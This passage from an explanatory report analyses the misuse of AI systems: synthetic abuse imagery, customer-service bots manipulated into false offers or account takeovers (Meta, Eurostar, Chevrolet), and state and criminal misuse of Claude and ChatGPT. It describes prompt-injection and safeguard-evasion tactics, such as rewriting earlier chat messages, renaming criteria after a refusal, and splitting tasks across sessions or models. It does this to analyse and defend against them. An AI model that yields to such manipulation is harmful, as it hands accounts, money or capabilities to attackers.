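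The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had published three of the annual risk reports that EU law requires, and none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and concludes that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them. If so, the case reflects one company's choices more than an inevitable result of image generators.

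An EU ban on AI "nudification" systems took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation's figures are narrower than CCDH's because the foundation counts only images that its analysts have seen and judged to meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex.

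InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that the new count covers only still images. For 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos, up 14% on the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500, and the 2026 figure is partly a recovery from a low year. The AI videos were also more severe, with analysts putting 65% of them in the gravest legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

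AI material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the foundation handles, and the foundation's counts depend on where analysts look and what they can recognise. Analysts often cannot tell synthetic images from photographs. Sometimes they know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened. Some of these children are survivors of earlier abuse. On one dark-web forum, analysts found 202 add-on models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

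Other children learn that someone has altered an ordinary picture of them. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) says that analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of the 420. The children themselves judge whether a picture is fake, and some fakes may come from ordinary editing software rather than AI. But the foundation warns that any such image exposes a child to extortion.

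### Severe for each victim and cheap to repeat

A single generated picture can do one person lasting damage, whereas recommenders mostly have small effects on very many people. Serious misuse is narrow in range, nearly all of it faking a person or making illegal imagery. But each further image takes almost no extra effort, so an abuser who would once have needed skill and an evening's work for each victim can now target a whole school class. Proving that a picture is fake does not undo the harm, and victims can rarely be sure that every copy is gone.

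Grok also shows how poorly the word "narrow" now fits many of these tools. It began as a general-purpose chatbot, and putting it inside X brought its image functions to a much wider audience, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains. Users could find a photograph, alter it and publish the result without leaving the platform. With most other generators, users have to find the photograph and publish the result themselves. One advantage of central control is that X could restrict the feature for everyone on the platform at once, which no developer can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

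Voice generation is also being merged into general-purpose models. With a separate voice-cloning tool, a fraudster still has to supply the words, whereas a general-purpose model that can speak can also write the script and answer the victim's questions.

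## How customer-service systems are misused

People who misuse a customer-service system usually want something the organisation running it controls, such as a refund, a discount or access to another customer's account. A fraudster using a cloned voice has to fool a person, but someone misusing a customer-service system only has to get a request past the organisation's software. The possible gain depends on what that software can do.

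### From stored answers to actions

The simplest customer-service system is a scripted bot, which can only display answers that staff wrote for the public, whatever an abuser types. Staff write perhaps two hundred answers in advance, with a few sample questions for each, and a small model learns from the samples which answer suits which question. Suppose a customer of an online shop types "my kettle arrived broken and I want my money back". The model assigns a probability to every stored answer. If "refund policy" gets 0.86 and the shop has set the minimum at 0.6, the bot displays the paragraph on refunds. If no answer reaches 0.6, the bot passes the customer to a person.

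In the second design, a language model answers from the shop's documents. The shop splits its policies and manuals into passages, and software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software does the same with the customer's message and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's. It then sends the language model those passages, the message and some standing instructions, such as "answer only questions about our products". The model writes a new answer, which can specifically address broken kettles.

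The model can also write things that nobody at the shop has approved. Someone misusing it may get it to reveal its instructions, quote an internal document loaded by mistake, promise a discount in the shop's name or do unrelated work. However, the output is only text, so promising a refund doesn't move any money.

A customer-service agent built on a language model can issue refunds itself. Its developers give the model functions to call, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. To issue a refund, the model outputs the function's name, the order number and the amount. An ordinary program reads this output and makes the payment, using the shop's access to the payment system. The program can first check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund is no more than the customer paid. If the developers leave out those checks, a customer could use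 a convincing false story to get a refund on someone else's order or for more than they paid.

Telephone banking menus could transfer money decades ago, but callers first had to enter a secret number, and they could not persuade the menu to accept a wrong one. A language-model agent can have the same powers while accepting requests in any wording, which makes it more useful to customers but also gives dishonest ones more ways to try to manipulate it.

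### A general-purpose model in a narrow job

When a company's chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, customers who get past its written instructions can use the model's other abilities. In December 2023, a visitor named Chris Bakke told a car dealer's ChatGPT-based chatbot in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot accepted. A scripted bot could not have done so, because nobody would have stored that answer in it. Bakke didn't get the car, since the chatbot couldn't sell cars.

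The restaurant chain Chipotle had a similar problem in 2026. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a post by Nishant Hooda, a software executive, that showed the chain's agent answering coding questions. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the bot, Pepper, could write new Python code as well as take burrito orders, and that one developer had worked out its server's communication protocol. Gizmodo also said Pepper ran on Amelia, an older conversation system from IPSoft, unlike newer bots that run on ChatGPT. A purely scripted system could not write new code on request, so some part of Pepper presumably used a language model by then, but it is unclear which model.

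Chipotle has since stopped the agent from holding irrelevant conversations. One way to do this is to have a second model reject off-topic messages before they reach the first. The filter has to be fairly loose, because real customers go off topic too. A strict filter may reject a customer who asks a restaurant's bot about allergies or writes half in Spanish.

The general abilities left in a customer-service bot probably give most abusers little extra help, since they can usually get free help with code or a scam email from a public chatbot. A company's bot lets them use a model at the company's expense. It may also give them some cover, because a developer that bans accounts for misuse may see the company's account and not the abuser's. CX Foundation called the Chipotle case a minor embarrassment at most, and argued that such failures become serious when they involve pricing, refunds, personal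 data or regulated advice.

A chatbot can also cost its owner money when the customer is honest. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the claim and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

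Moffatt relied on the answer in good faith, so the company was liable for the malfunction. Bakke dictated the answer himself and knew that no dealer would sell a new car for a dollar. Courts generally don't enforce an offer that the other side knows to be a mistake, so he would probably have lost if he had sued. To distinguish error from misuse, a company has to keep the whole conversation, because the chatbot's answer alone doesn't show which occurred.

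### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced the worldwide launch of its AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish". The assistant typically replied in under five seconds. It could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to add the same abilities on Instagram. On its product page, Meta contrasts the assistant with "traditional help centers that just point you to articles".

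Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. This is much harder than helping someone who has already logged in, because a locked-out user lacks the usual proof of identity and a thief can tell the same story.

Videos of the attack spread on the messaging service Telegram at the end of May. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, the attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be in or near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the attacker's request from one video. The request began "Just link my new email address" and gave the target's username and the attacker's email address.

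The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the attacker typed it into the chat. A "Reset Password" button then appeared, according to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026). The attacker chose a new password and took control of the account.

The code made the process look secure, but it proved only that a person controlled the email address it was sent to, not that they owned the Instagram account. To verify ownership, Meta would have had to send the code to the address already on file or ask for some other evidence.

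Meta had other defences. In its launch announcement, it had praised a different AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The VPN would have hidden the new location. Some attackers also faced an automated identity check. The Decoder, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, reports that they passed it by using AI video generators to turn the victim's public photographs into realistic selfie clips. If so, the attackers used a synthesis system to get a false identity past a customer-service system.

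#### How many accounts

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that Meta reported 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The entry dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. That is an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, though the daily number probably rose once the videos were circulating.

The true total may be smaller. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code sent to a phone) and whose accounts an outsider had likely entered. Meta called the number an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to recover their own accounts.

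Drawing on internal documents, Isaac and Tan (2026) report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that the bug affected roughly 34,000 accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The success rate of nearly 60% is very high for an attack that took a few typed sentences. Two-factor authentication may explain many of the failures. Krebs on Security reported that, according to the attackers, the method did not work on accounts that had it, and judged that even codes sent by text message would probably have blocked the attack.

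Many attackers wanted the usernames. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* explains that short names claimed by Instagram's first users can sell for thousands of dollars, and that thieves previously had to trick the owner, bribe phone company staff or break into an email account to get one. The hackers behind one video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Others posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Similar messages appeared on the Obama White House's dormant account, but Meta disputed that the attackers had used the same method there.

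An intruder could also read private messages, dates of birth and phone numbers, and access linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at. Some owners told 404 Media that they could find no way to reach a human about the problem.

Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, cancelled outstanding reset links and required a security check on the affected accounts. On 1 June, its spokesman Andy Stone said the problem was fixed. More users reported losing access the next day, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Some of those users may have been locked out by Meta's security check, which blocked owners until they proved their identity. The check would not explain the claims on Telegram, but people selling stolen accounts had a reason to make them.

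#### The chatbot or the account system

Meta blamed a bug in ordinary software. It told Nebraska's attorney general that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that the bug, in "a separate code path", had prevented the system from checking whether the email address matched the account. Stone likewise said that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

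Meta said the reset link went to an address with no connection to the account, but in the videos the attackers appeared to have the assistant add the new address to the account first. These may be the same process as seen by Meta and by the attackers. In either version, the system let a stranger choose where it sent the proof of ownership.

The security expert Bruce Schneier blamed the technology. The day before Meta sent its letter, he argued that Meta had probably blocked this one tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class". On this view, chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough to handle account recovery.

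The software developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the way Meta had connected the chatbot. He thought the attack barely qualified as prompt injection, since the hackers had simply asked for what they wanted. He advised against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step.

Security researchers have long called this kind of flaw a "confused deputy". As SecurityWeek explains, an attacker who lacks a privilege tricks a deputy that has it into acting on the attacker's behalf. Meta's assistant had access to account-management systems that the person typing could not reach.

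Willison's diagnosis fits the evidence best. The hackers needed no clever wording, and they could have taken the same accounts through a plain web form with the same missing check. Meta also planned to repair the authentication check, not the language model. But this only partly supports Meta's defence, because Meta chose to connect the assistant to password resets and offer it to people who had not logged in. If the tool worked as intended, Meta intended it to pass on an address supplied by a stranger and relied entirely on other software to reject it.

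Schneier's argument is stronger where no fixed rule can settle the matter. A program can compare two email addresses perfectly, but it cannot so easily decide whether a customer's kettle arrived broken, or whether somebody who has lost both phone and email owns an account. A rule that sends reset links only to the address on file would have stopped these takeovers, but it would also shut out the people who most need account recovery. Meta has some reason to want a more flexible system. It told Isaac and Tan that automated agents had produced a 30% increase in a year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

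Fraudsters have long talked support staff into handing over accounts, so The Next Web seems too confident in writing that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as eager to help as human staff and just as easy to trick. But a badly trained employee makes mistakes on one shift, while anyone who opens the chat can exploit a flaw in the assistant, at any hour, until somebody repairs it.

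### What the system is permitted to do

A chatbot at the rail operator Eurostar had flaws that took more skill to exploit than Meta's and did far less damage. Chat software commonly resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one so that the model can follow the conversation. The security firm Pen Test Partners found that Eurostar's system properly checked only the latest message, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. A user could therefore send a harmless new message and rewrite an older one to contain forbidden instructions. The testers got past the chatbot's restrictions and extracted details of its internal set-up, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. They could also insert web code into its replies.

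But Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database, so it had no bookings or passport details to reveal. Pen Test Partners warned that the same weaknesses could become much more serious if the chatbot gained such access. The blogger mldangelo objected to calling them vulnerabilities, since the testers had not shown that they could reach another user's data or take any unauthorised action. mldangelo cited OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which holds that severity depends on what a model is allowed to access and do. That is right about the damage at the time, but a company that plans to add bookings later would still want to know about the flaws before doing so.

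Limiting how much a customer-service system can refund can reduce losses from fraud more than making the system harder to fool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop's refund agent receives 10,000 dishonest claims a month and wrongly accepts 3% of them. If it can refund up to $500 and every cheat asks for the maximum, the shop loses $150,000 a month. Better training that halves the error rate reduces the loss to $75,000. Lowering the limit to $50 reduces it to $15,000 without improving the model, although staff then have to handle every larger claim.

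The number of attempts each person is allowed also matters. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). With a limit of three attempts, the chance is about 9%. A chatbot can't detect that a customer has come back with a slightly different story unless its developers have given it a record of the earlier attempts.

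An attacker can exploit a chatbot's permissions without using the chat window. In 2025, thieves stole the access credentials of Drift, Salesloft's sales and support chatbot, and used them to copy data from other systems belonging to Salesloft's customers.

Resetting a password is harder to make safe than giving a refund, because a company can limit a refund to $50, but whoever resets a password gets the whole account. A company can still have the program send the reset link only to an address on file, delay the change for a few days while it warns the owner, or leave the decision to trained staff. These safeguards slow recovery for honest users, and speed was a large part of what Meta had offered them. After the takeovers, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, but left its other AI support products running, according to the documents that Isaac and Tan describe.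 In the same month, it introduced an agent that other businesses can use to take bookings and complete transactions.

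## Why one language model can serve many kinds of misuse

Anyone who misuses a customer-service agent has to work within the limits its owner sets, but someone who uses a language model directly can switch to an unrelated task. The same model may therefore help one person write propaganda and another steer a rocket.

The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In these operations, people misused its Claude models in seven areas.

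| Area | One of the cases | What people used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Espionage against Ukrainian and other European governments | Building phishing sites, and rewriting malware that security products had detected |
| Influence operations | Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts and scores for employees' articles |
| Surveillance | A phone-interception platform for Mali's state intelligence service | Designing and writing the software |
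| Scams and fraud | A network of dating apps with invented members | Holding the members' conversations |
| Biology | A grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | The hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the text |
| Conventional weapons | A guided rocket in northern Yemen | Guidance and control software |
| Distillation | Campaigns by seven AI labs based in China | Answers and reasoning on which to train other models |

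Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It can also report only the misuse it detects. The cases therefore can't show how common each kind of misuse is or how much goes undetected, but one genuine case in each area is enough to show how wide the range is.

Apart from one distillation case, people used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the range of misuse did not depend on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Using a model also did not guarantee success. The Yemeni group test-fired its rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

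### The same abilities in different projects

People can give a language model a new task just by writing a new request, so they can easily reuse a method from one project in another. One Kenyan user had Claude write batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. According to Anthropic, the same user applied the same template, word for word, to advertising for shops and brands.

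People who lack a technical skill can also get help by asking in plain language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user, probably in China, who wanted to install the face-swapping program FaceFusion. The user claimed to be a novice, asked for simple step-by-step instructions and uploaded a screenshot of the computer's specifications. ChatGPT took its answer from FaceFusion's public website and documentation, so the uplift was probably small. But the case shows how someone can use a general-purpose model to get a synthesis system working.

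The range of misuse is wide mainly because very different projects consist of similar tasks. Nearly all involve writing, and many also need code, translation and a plan. A less obvious shared task is judging texts against a list of criteria. Chinese operators had Claude score news articles and posts for political sensitivity, the manager of the radio operation had it score employees' work, and the AI company Zhipu had it score training data. A teacher might use the same ability to mark essays.

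A model's ability to criticise drafts can also serve many kinds of misuse. One user in China wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and told Claude to criticise each draft as a hostile expert reviewer would. Another user, who was trying to recruit informants in Syria, told it to play an Arabic-speaking consultant and check messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. Making a model better at reviewing business plans probably makes it better at these tasks too.

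The recruiter in Syria wanted information about Uyghur fighters who had joined the country's new army. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the recruiter was a contractor for Chinese state security. Other software collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because of money trouble or separation from their families. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and formatted the results for the recruiter's superiors. Claude refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation.

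The recruiter spoke no Arabic. A human interpreter could have done the translation, perhaps better, but the recruiter would have had to find one who knew the dialect and could keep a secret.

### A surveillance platform built by one consultant

A language model can also write a program that does a job without the model. The clearest example is Lakana 360, the platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic believes an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who had a single Claude subscription, probably built it.

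The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Its bottom layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other parts recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings and match individuals to the national biometric register. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the component no longer requires a warrant, a change the consultant requested.

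Claude designed and wrote software for the platform, but it did not analyse the intercepted calls or write the dossiers. The finished platform uses other language models, which run on the customer's own computers. The state presumably had to arrange access to the phone networks and registers, and its officers choose which numbers to look up.

Anthropic's ban therefore stopped the consultant's work with Claude but left the platform running. An abuser can thus use a general-purpose model to build a narrow application that runs without it. A security unit in Iran did something similar on a smaller scale, using Claude to build a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but harvested people's identities from social networks.

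Anthropic does not say whom the Malian service has tracked with Lakana 360 or how well it works. The danger is real, since Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures. Mali may not have needed Claude to get such a platform, because companies already sell surveillance systems to governments. Claude probably mainly lowered the cost. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not change who governments target.

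### A radio operation run from one account

The Malian consultant mainly needed code. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude for almost every kind of office work. The operator produced daily content for the local station Radio Lengo Songo in coordination with Russian state media. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017.

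The operator chose the subjects and talking points, which favoured Russia and the local government and attacked France. Claude turned them into briefings, scripts, graphics and posts, under instructions to avoid formatting that looked AI-generated. It also wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

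Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator switched to citing anonymous sources.

Using one model for all these stages made it easy to keep them consistent. The operator could apply the same political line to the scripts, the contracts and the scores without explaining it to a writer, a lawyer and a personnel manager. Anthropic found that other influence operations kept their instructions in files and reused them almost unchanged over hundreds of sessions. People who worked from the same files could produce matching propaganda without knowing one another.

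However, the radio operation got its audience from the station, which broadcast the content every day, and from local news outlets that carried it, not from Claude. For this reason, Anthropic put the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, which it uses to rate influence operations. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

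A French advertising agency, LKM Company, published far more but reached far fewer people. Its network put out at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. The agency sold its services to both sides of politics, and Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic saw little sign that real people were reading the articles, and put the operation in Category Two. Anthropic also says it stopped the network before an audience could build, so the low rating does not prove that the method would have failed.

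### Making material and finding an audience

OpenAI's reports also suggest that a language model helps more with producing material than with getting people to see it. The February report describes seven operations, which cover scams, social engineering and political influence. In one, a user linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 and came from an account with 827.

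In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, although the posts OpenAI found had attracted almost no attention. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. An organisation of that size can continue largely unaffected if one model becomes unavailable to it.

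OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers only two operations, both probably from China, but better shows how many tasks one group may give a model. The first group asked for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. It also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms and for help with work reports about avoiding detection. The second group asked for cartoons attacking US tariffs, comments in several languages and a concept for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave that group about 500 words on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI put the activity in Category One.

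Neither report has a case on weapons or biology, but Anthropic's does. The difference may reflect what each company chose to publish more than what people do with ChatGPT and Claude.

In October 2026, OpenAI put an operation in Category Five for the first time, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators, who targeted Latin America, used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. They also ran a fake research centre. Much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

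### Copying a model copies its range

In Anthropic's seventh area, distillation, the model itself is the target. A "student" model usually learns by predicting the next token, as in pre-training, but on the "teacher" model's saved answers. If those answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the student learns to produce similar steps.

A rival could copy a bank's loan model in much the same way, by submitting rows of figures and recording the probabilities that come back. The copy would only predict repayment, however many probabilities the rival collected, because the original does nothing else. By contrast, a language model's answers to coding questions show how to break a problem into parts, test a result and correct a mistake, skills that are useful in many other subjects. The model trained on these answers usually starts as a pre-trained language model, so it can apply the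 better reasoning to the broad knowledge it already has.

Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities, including in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges copied to train it contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, but the company does not describe the experiments or say how large the gains were. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, says that distillation preserves selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Both claims can be true, because a distilled model may be able to attempt nearly everything the original can but do most of it less well.

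A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs does not automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities. Filters and account checks run as separate software on the original developer's servers, and the student learns from the teacher's refusals only if its training data include them.

Anthropic published figures for five of the seven labs it accused:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
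|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Of the other two labs, SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to American models.

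The totals are a poor measure of how much ability each company gained. Zhipu, for example, used most of one batch of more than 3 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Small collections can also be useful. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made 10,750 training examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models.

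Chinese officials had rejected similar accusations before Anthropic published these figures. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations lacked actual evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

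Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. It objects to covert copying on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen credentials. Pointing out that everyone distils does not rebut that objection. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot easily check the numbers it reports.

The risk of misuse depends less on whether the copying was authorised than on what the developer does with the student model. If a developer trains a student with permission but then publishes it without safeguards, it will be just as useful to a criminal as a stolen copy. Developers can also use distillation to make narrower systems. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* describes researchers linked to the Chinese military who used the outputs of powerful models to train small, specialised ones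 that run on local computers.

### What changes when the tools are in one place

Criminals already had all these tools before language models. They could hire programmers and translators, buy hacking software and pay people to write fake comments. CyberScoop noted that in OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, governments and criminals mostly used AI to make established hacking methods more efficient or larger in scale. Anthropic also calls the cyberattacks in its own report "familiar". None relied on a technique entirely new to defenders, but Anthropic says the economics have changed.

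The objection that language models have so far added few new kinds of harm is largely right. But in the formula for expected harm, they increase the number of people who can attempt each harm and how often those people can attempt it.

The people who gain most from misusing a language model are probably those who could not have put a team together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project needs six helpers and each independently has a 10% chance of backing out and telling somebody. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Someone who can replace all six with a language model avoids that risk.

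People who misuse a language model also risk detection, because its developer may be watching. Anthropic says that it may see an influence operation while people are still building it, whereas a social network usually sees one only once its content is circulating. A user who brings every stage of a project to one model shows the developer more of the project than any single supplier would have seen before. Careful users therefore divide the work, as the Yemeni group did when it spread its rocket software over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose.

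A model's refusal is also easier to get around than a person's. Claude declined to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to a Chinese police academy. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A human assistant who had refused the first request would probably have been suspicious of the next.

A general-purpose model also makes it easier to move from one kind of harm to another. An account linked to Iran used Claude to track US warships from public data and collect the names of American personnel from photo captions. The same account used it to design parts of a domestic surveillance system that combined number-plate recognition with phone tracking. The two projects had little subject matter in common, but both involved gathering data, writing code and organising the results.

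Well-organised groups gain less, since they already have specialists and often use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that using several models was becoming more common, and gave the example of an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. The dating-app operators likewise used another company's model to make their pictures.

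People can also use several models to get around refusals. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Its developers built it to use a competitor's more permissive model for any request Claude was likely to refuse.

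## How severe misuse of language models can become

Most cases of misuse that developers have uncovered did limited damage, but one rare, extreme harm can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people use a language model for 10,000 successful scams a year and take $5,000 each time, so the victims lose $50 million a year. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses the same model to cause a loss of $100 billion, for instance by crippling a large country's payment systems. The expected loss from that event is $100 million a year, twice the loss from the scams.

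The event doesn't happen in a typical year, so a total of actual losses includes only the scams. The comparison also depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 chance.

| Yearly chance of the $100 billion loss | Expected cost per year | Compared with $50 million of scams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 20 times as much |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Twice as much |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | The same |
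| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | A fifth as much |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and a few years without the disaster would do little to settle it. A decade would pass without the disaster 99% of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and 90% of the time if it were 1 in 100. As a rule of thumb, *n* years without an event rule out yearly chances above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below the break-even point of 1 in 2,000 would therefore take about 6,000 years without the disaster, and the models and their users would have to stay the same for all that time.

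The expected cost also doesn't reflect whether losses are spread over many years or come all at once. Banks and their customers can absorb $50 million of fraud every year, but a sudden loss of $100 billion could bring down institutions that many other people rely on.

Researchers can estimate the unknown probability only indirectly, mostly by testing what models can do and how much they help the people who use them.

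### What a model adds to existing tools

Only the risk that a model adds can be attributed to it. If attackers could cause the $100 billion loss just as easily with older tools, withdrawing the model would leave the 1 in 1,000 chance unchanged. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added risk "marginal risk" and proposes six steps for assessing it. The paper is about models whose weights anyone can download, but the steps also work for other models.

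An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the next two steps, the analyst assesses how much of this harm already happens without the model and how well existing defences deal with it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that the model increases the harm. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could respond to the increase, and finally sets out the uncertainties and assumptions.

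The early steps can change the risk assessment. For example, if an email filter catches fraudulent messages equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, the model adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the six were wrong.

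Kapoor and colleagues also judged the added risk from open models in two cases. They considered it substantial for sexual images made without consent, because people were already adapting open image generators to depict particular victims and there was no practical way to recall the software. They considered it low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find flaws.

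In early 2024, the clearest added risk came from a narrow kind of generator. But the low rating for software flaws rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since then, so the rating is out of date. The framework remains more useful than its results because readers can see which assumption to re-examine.

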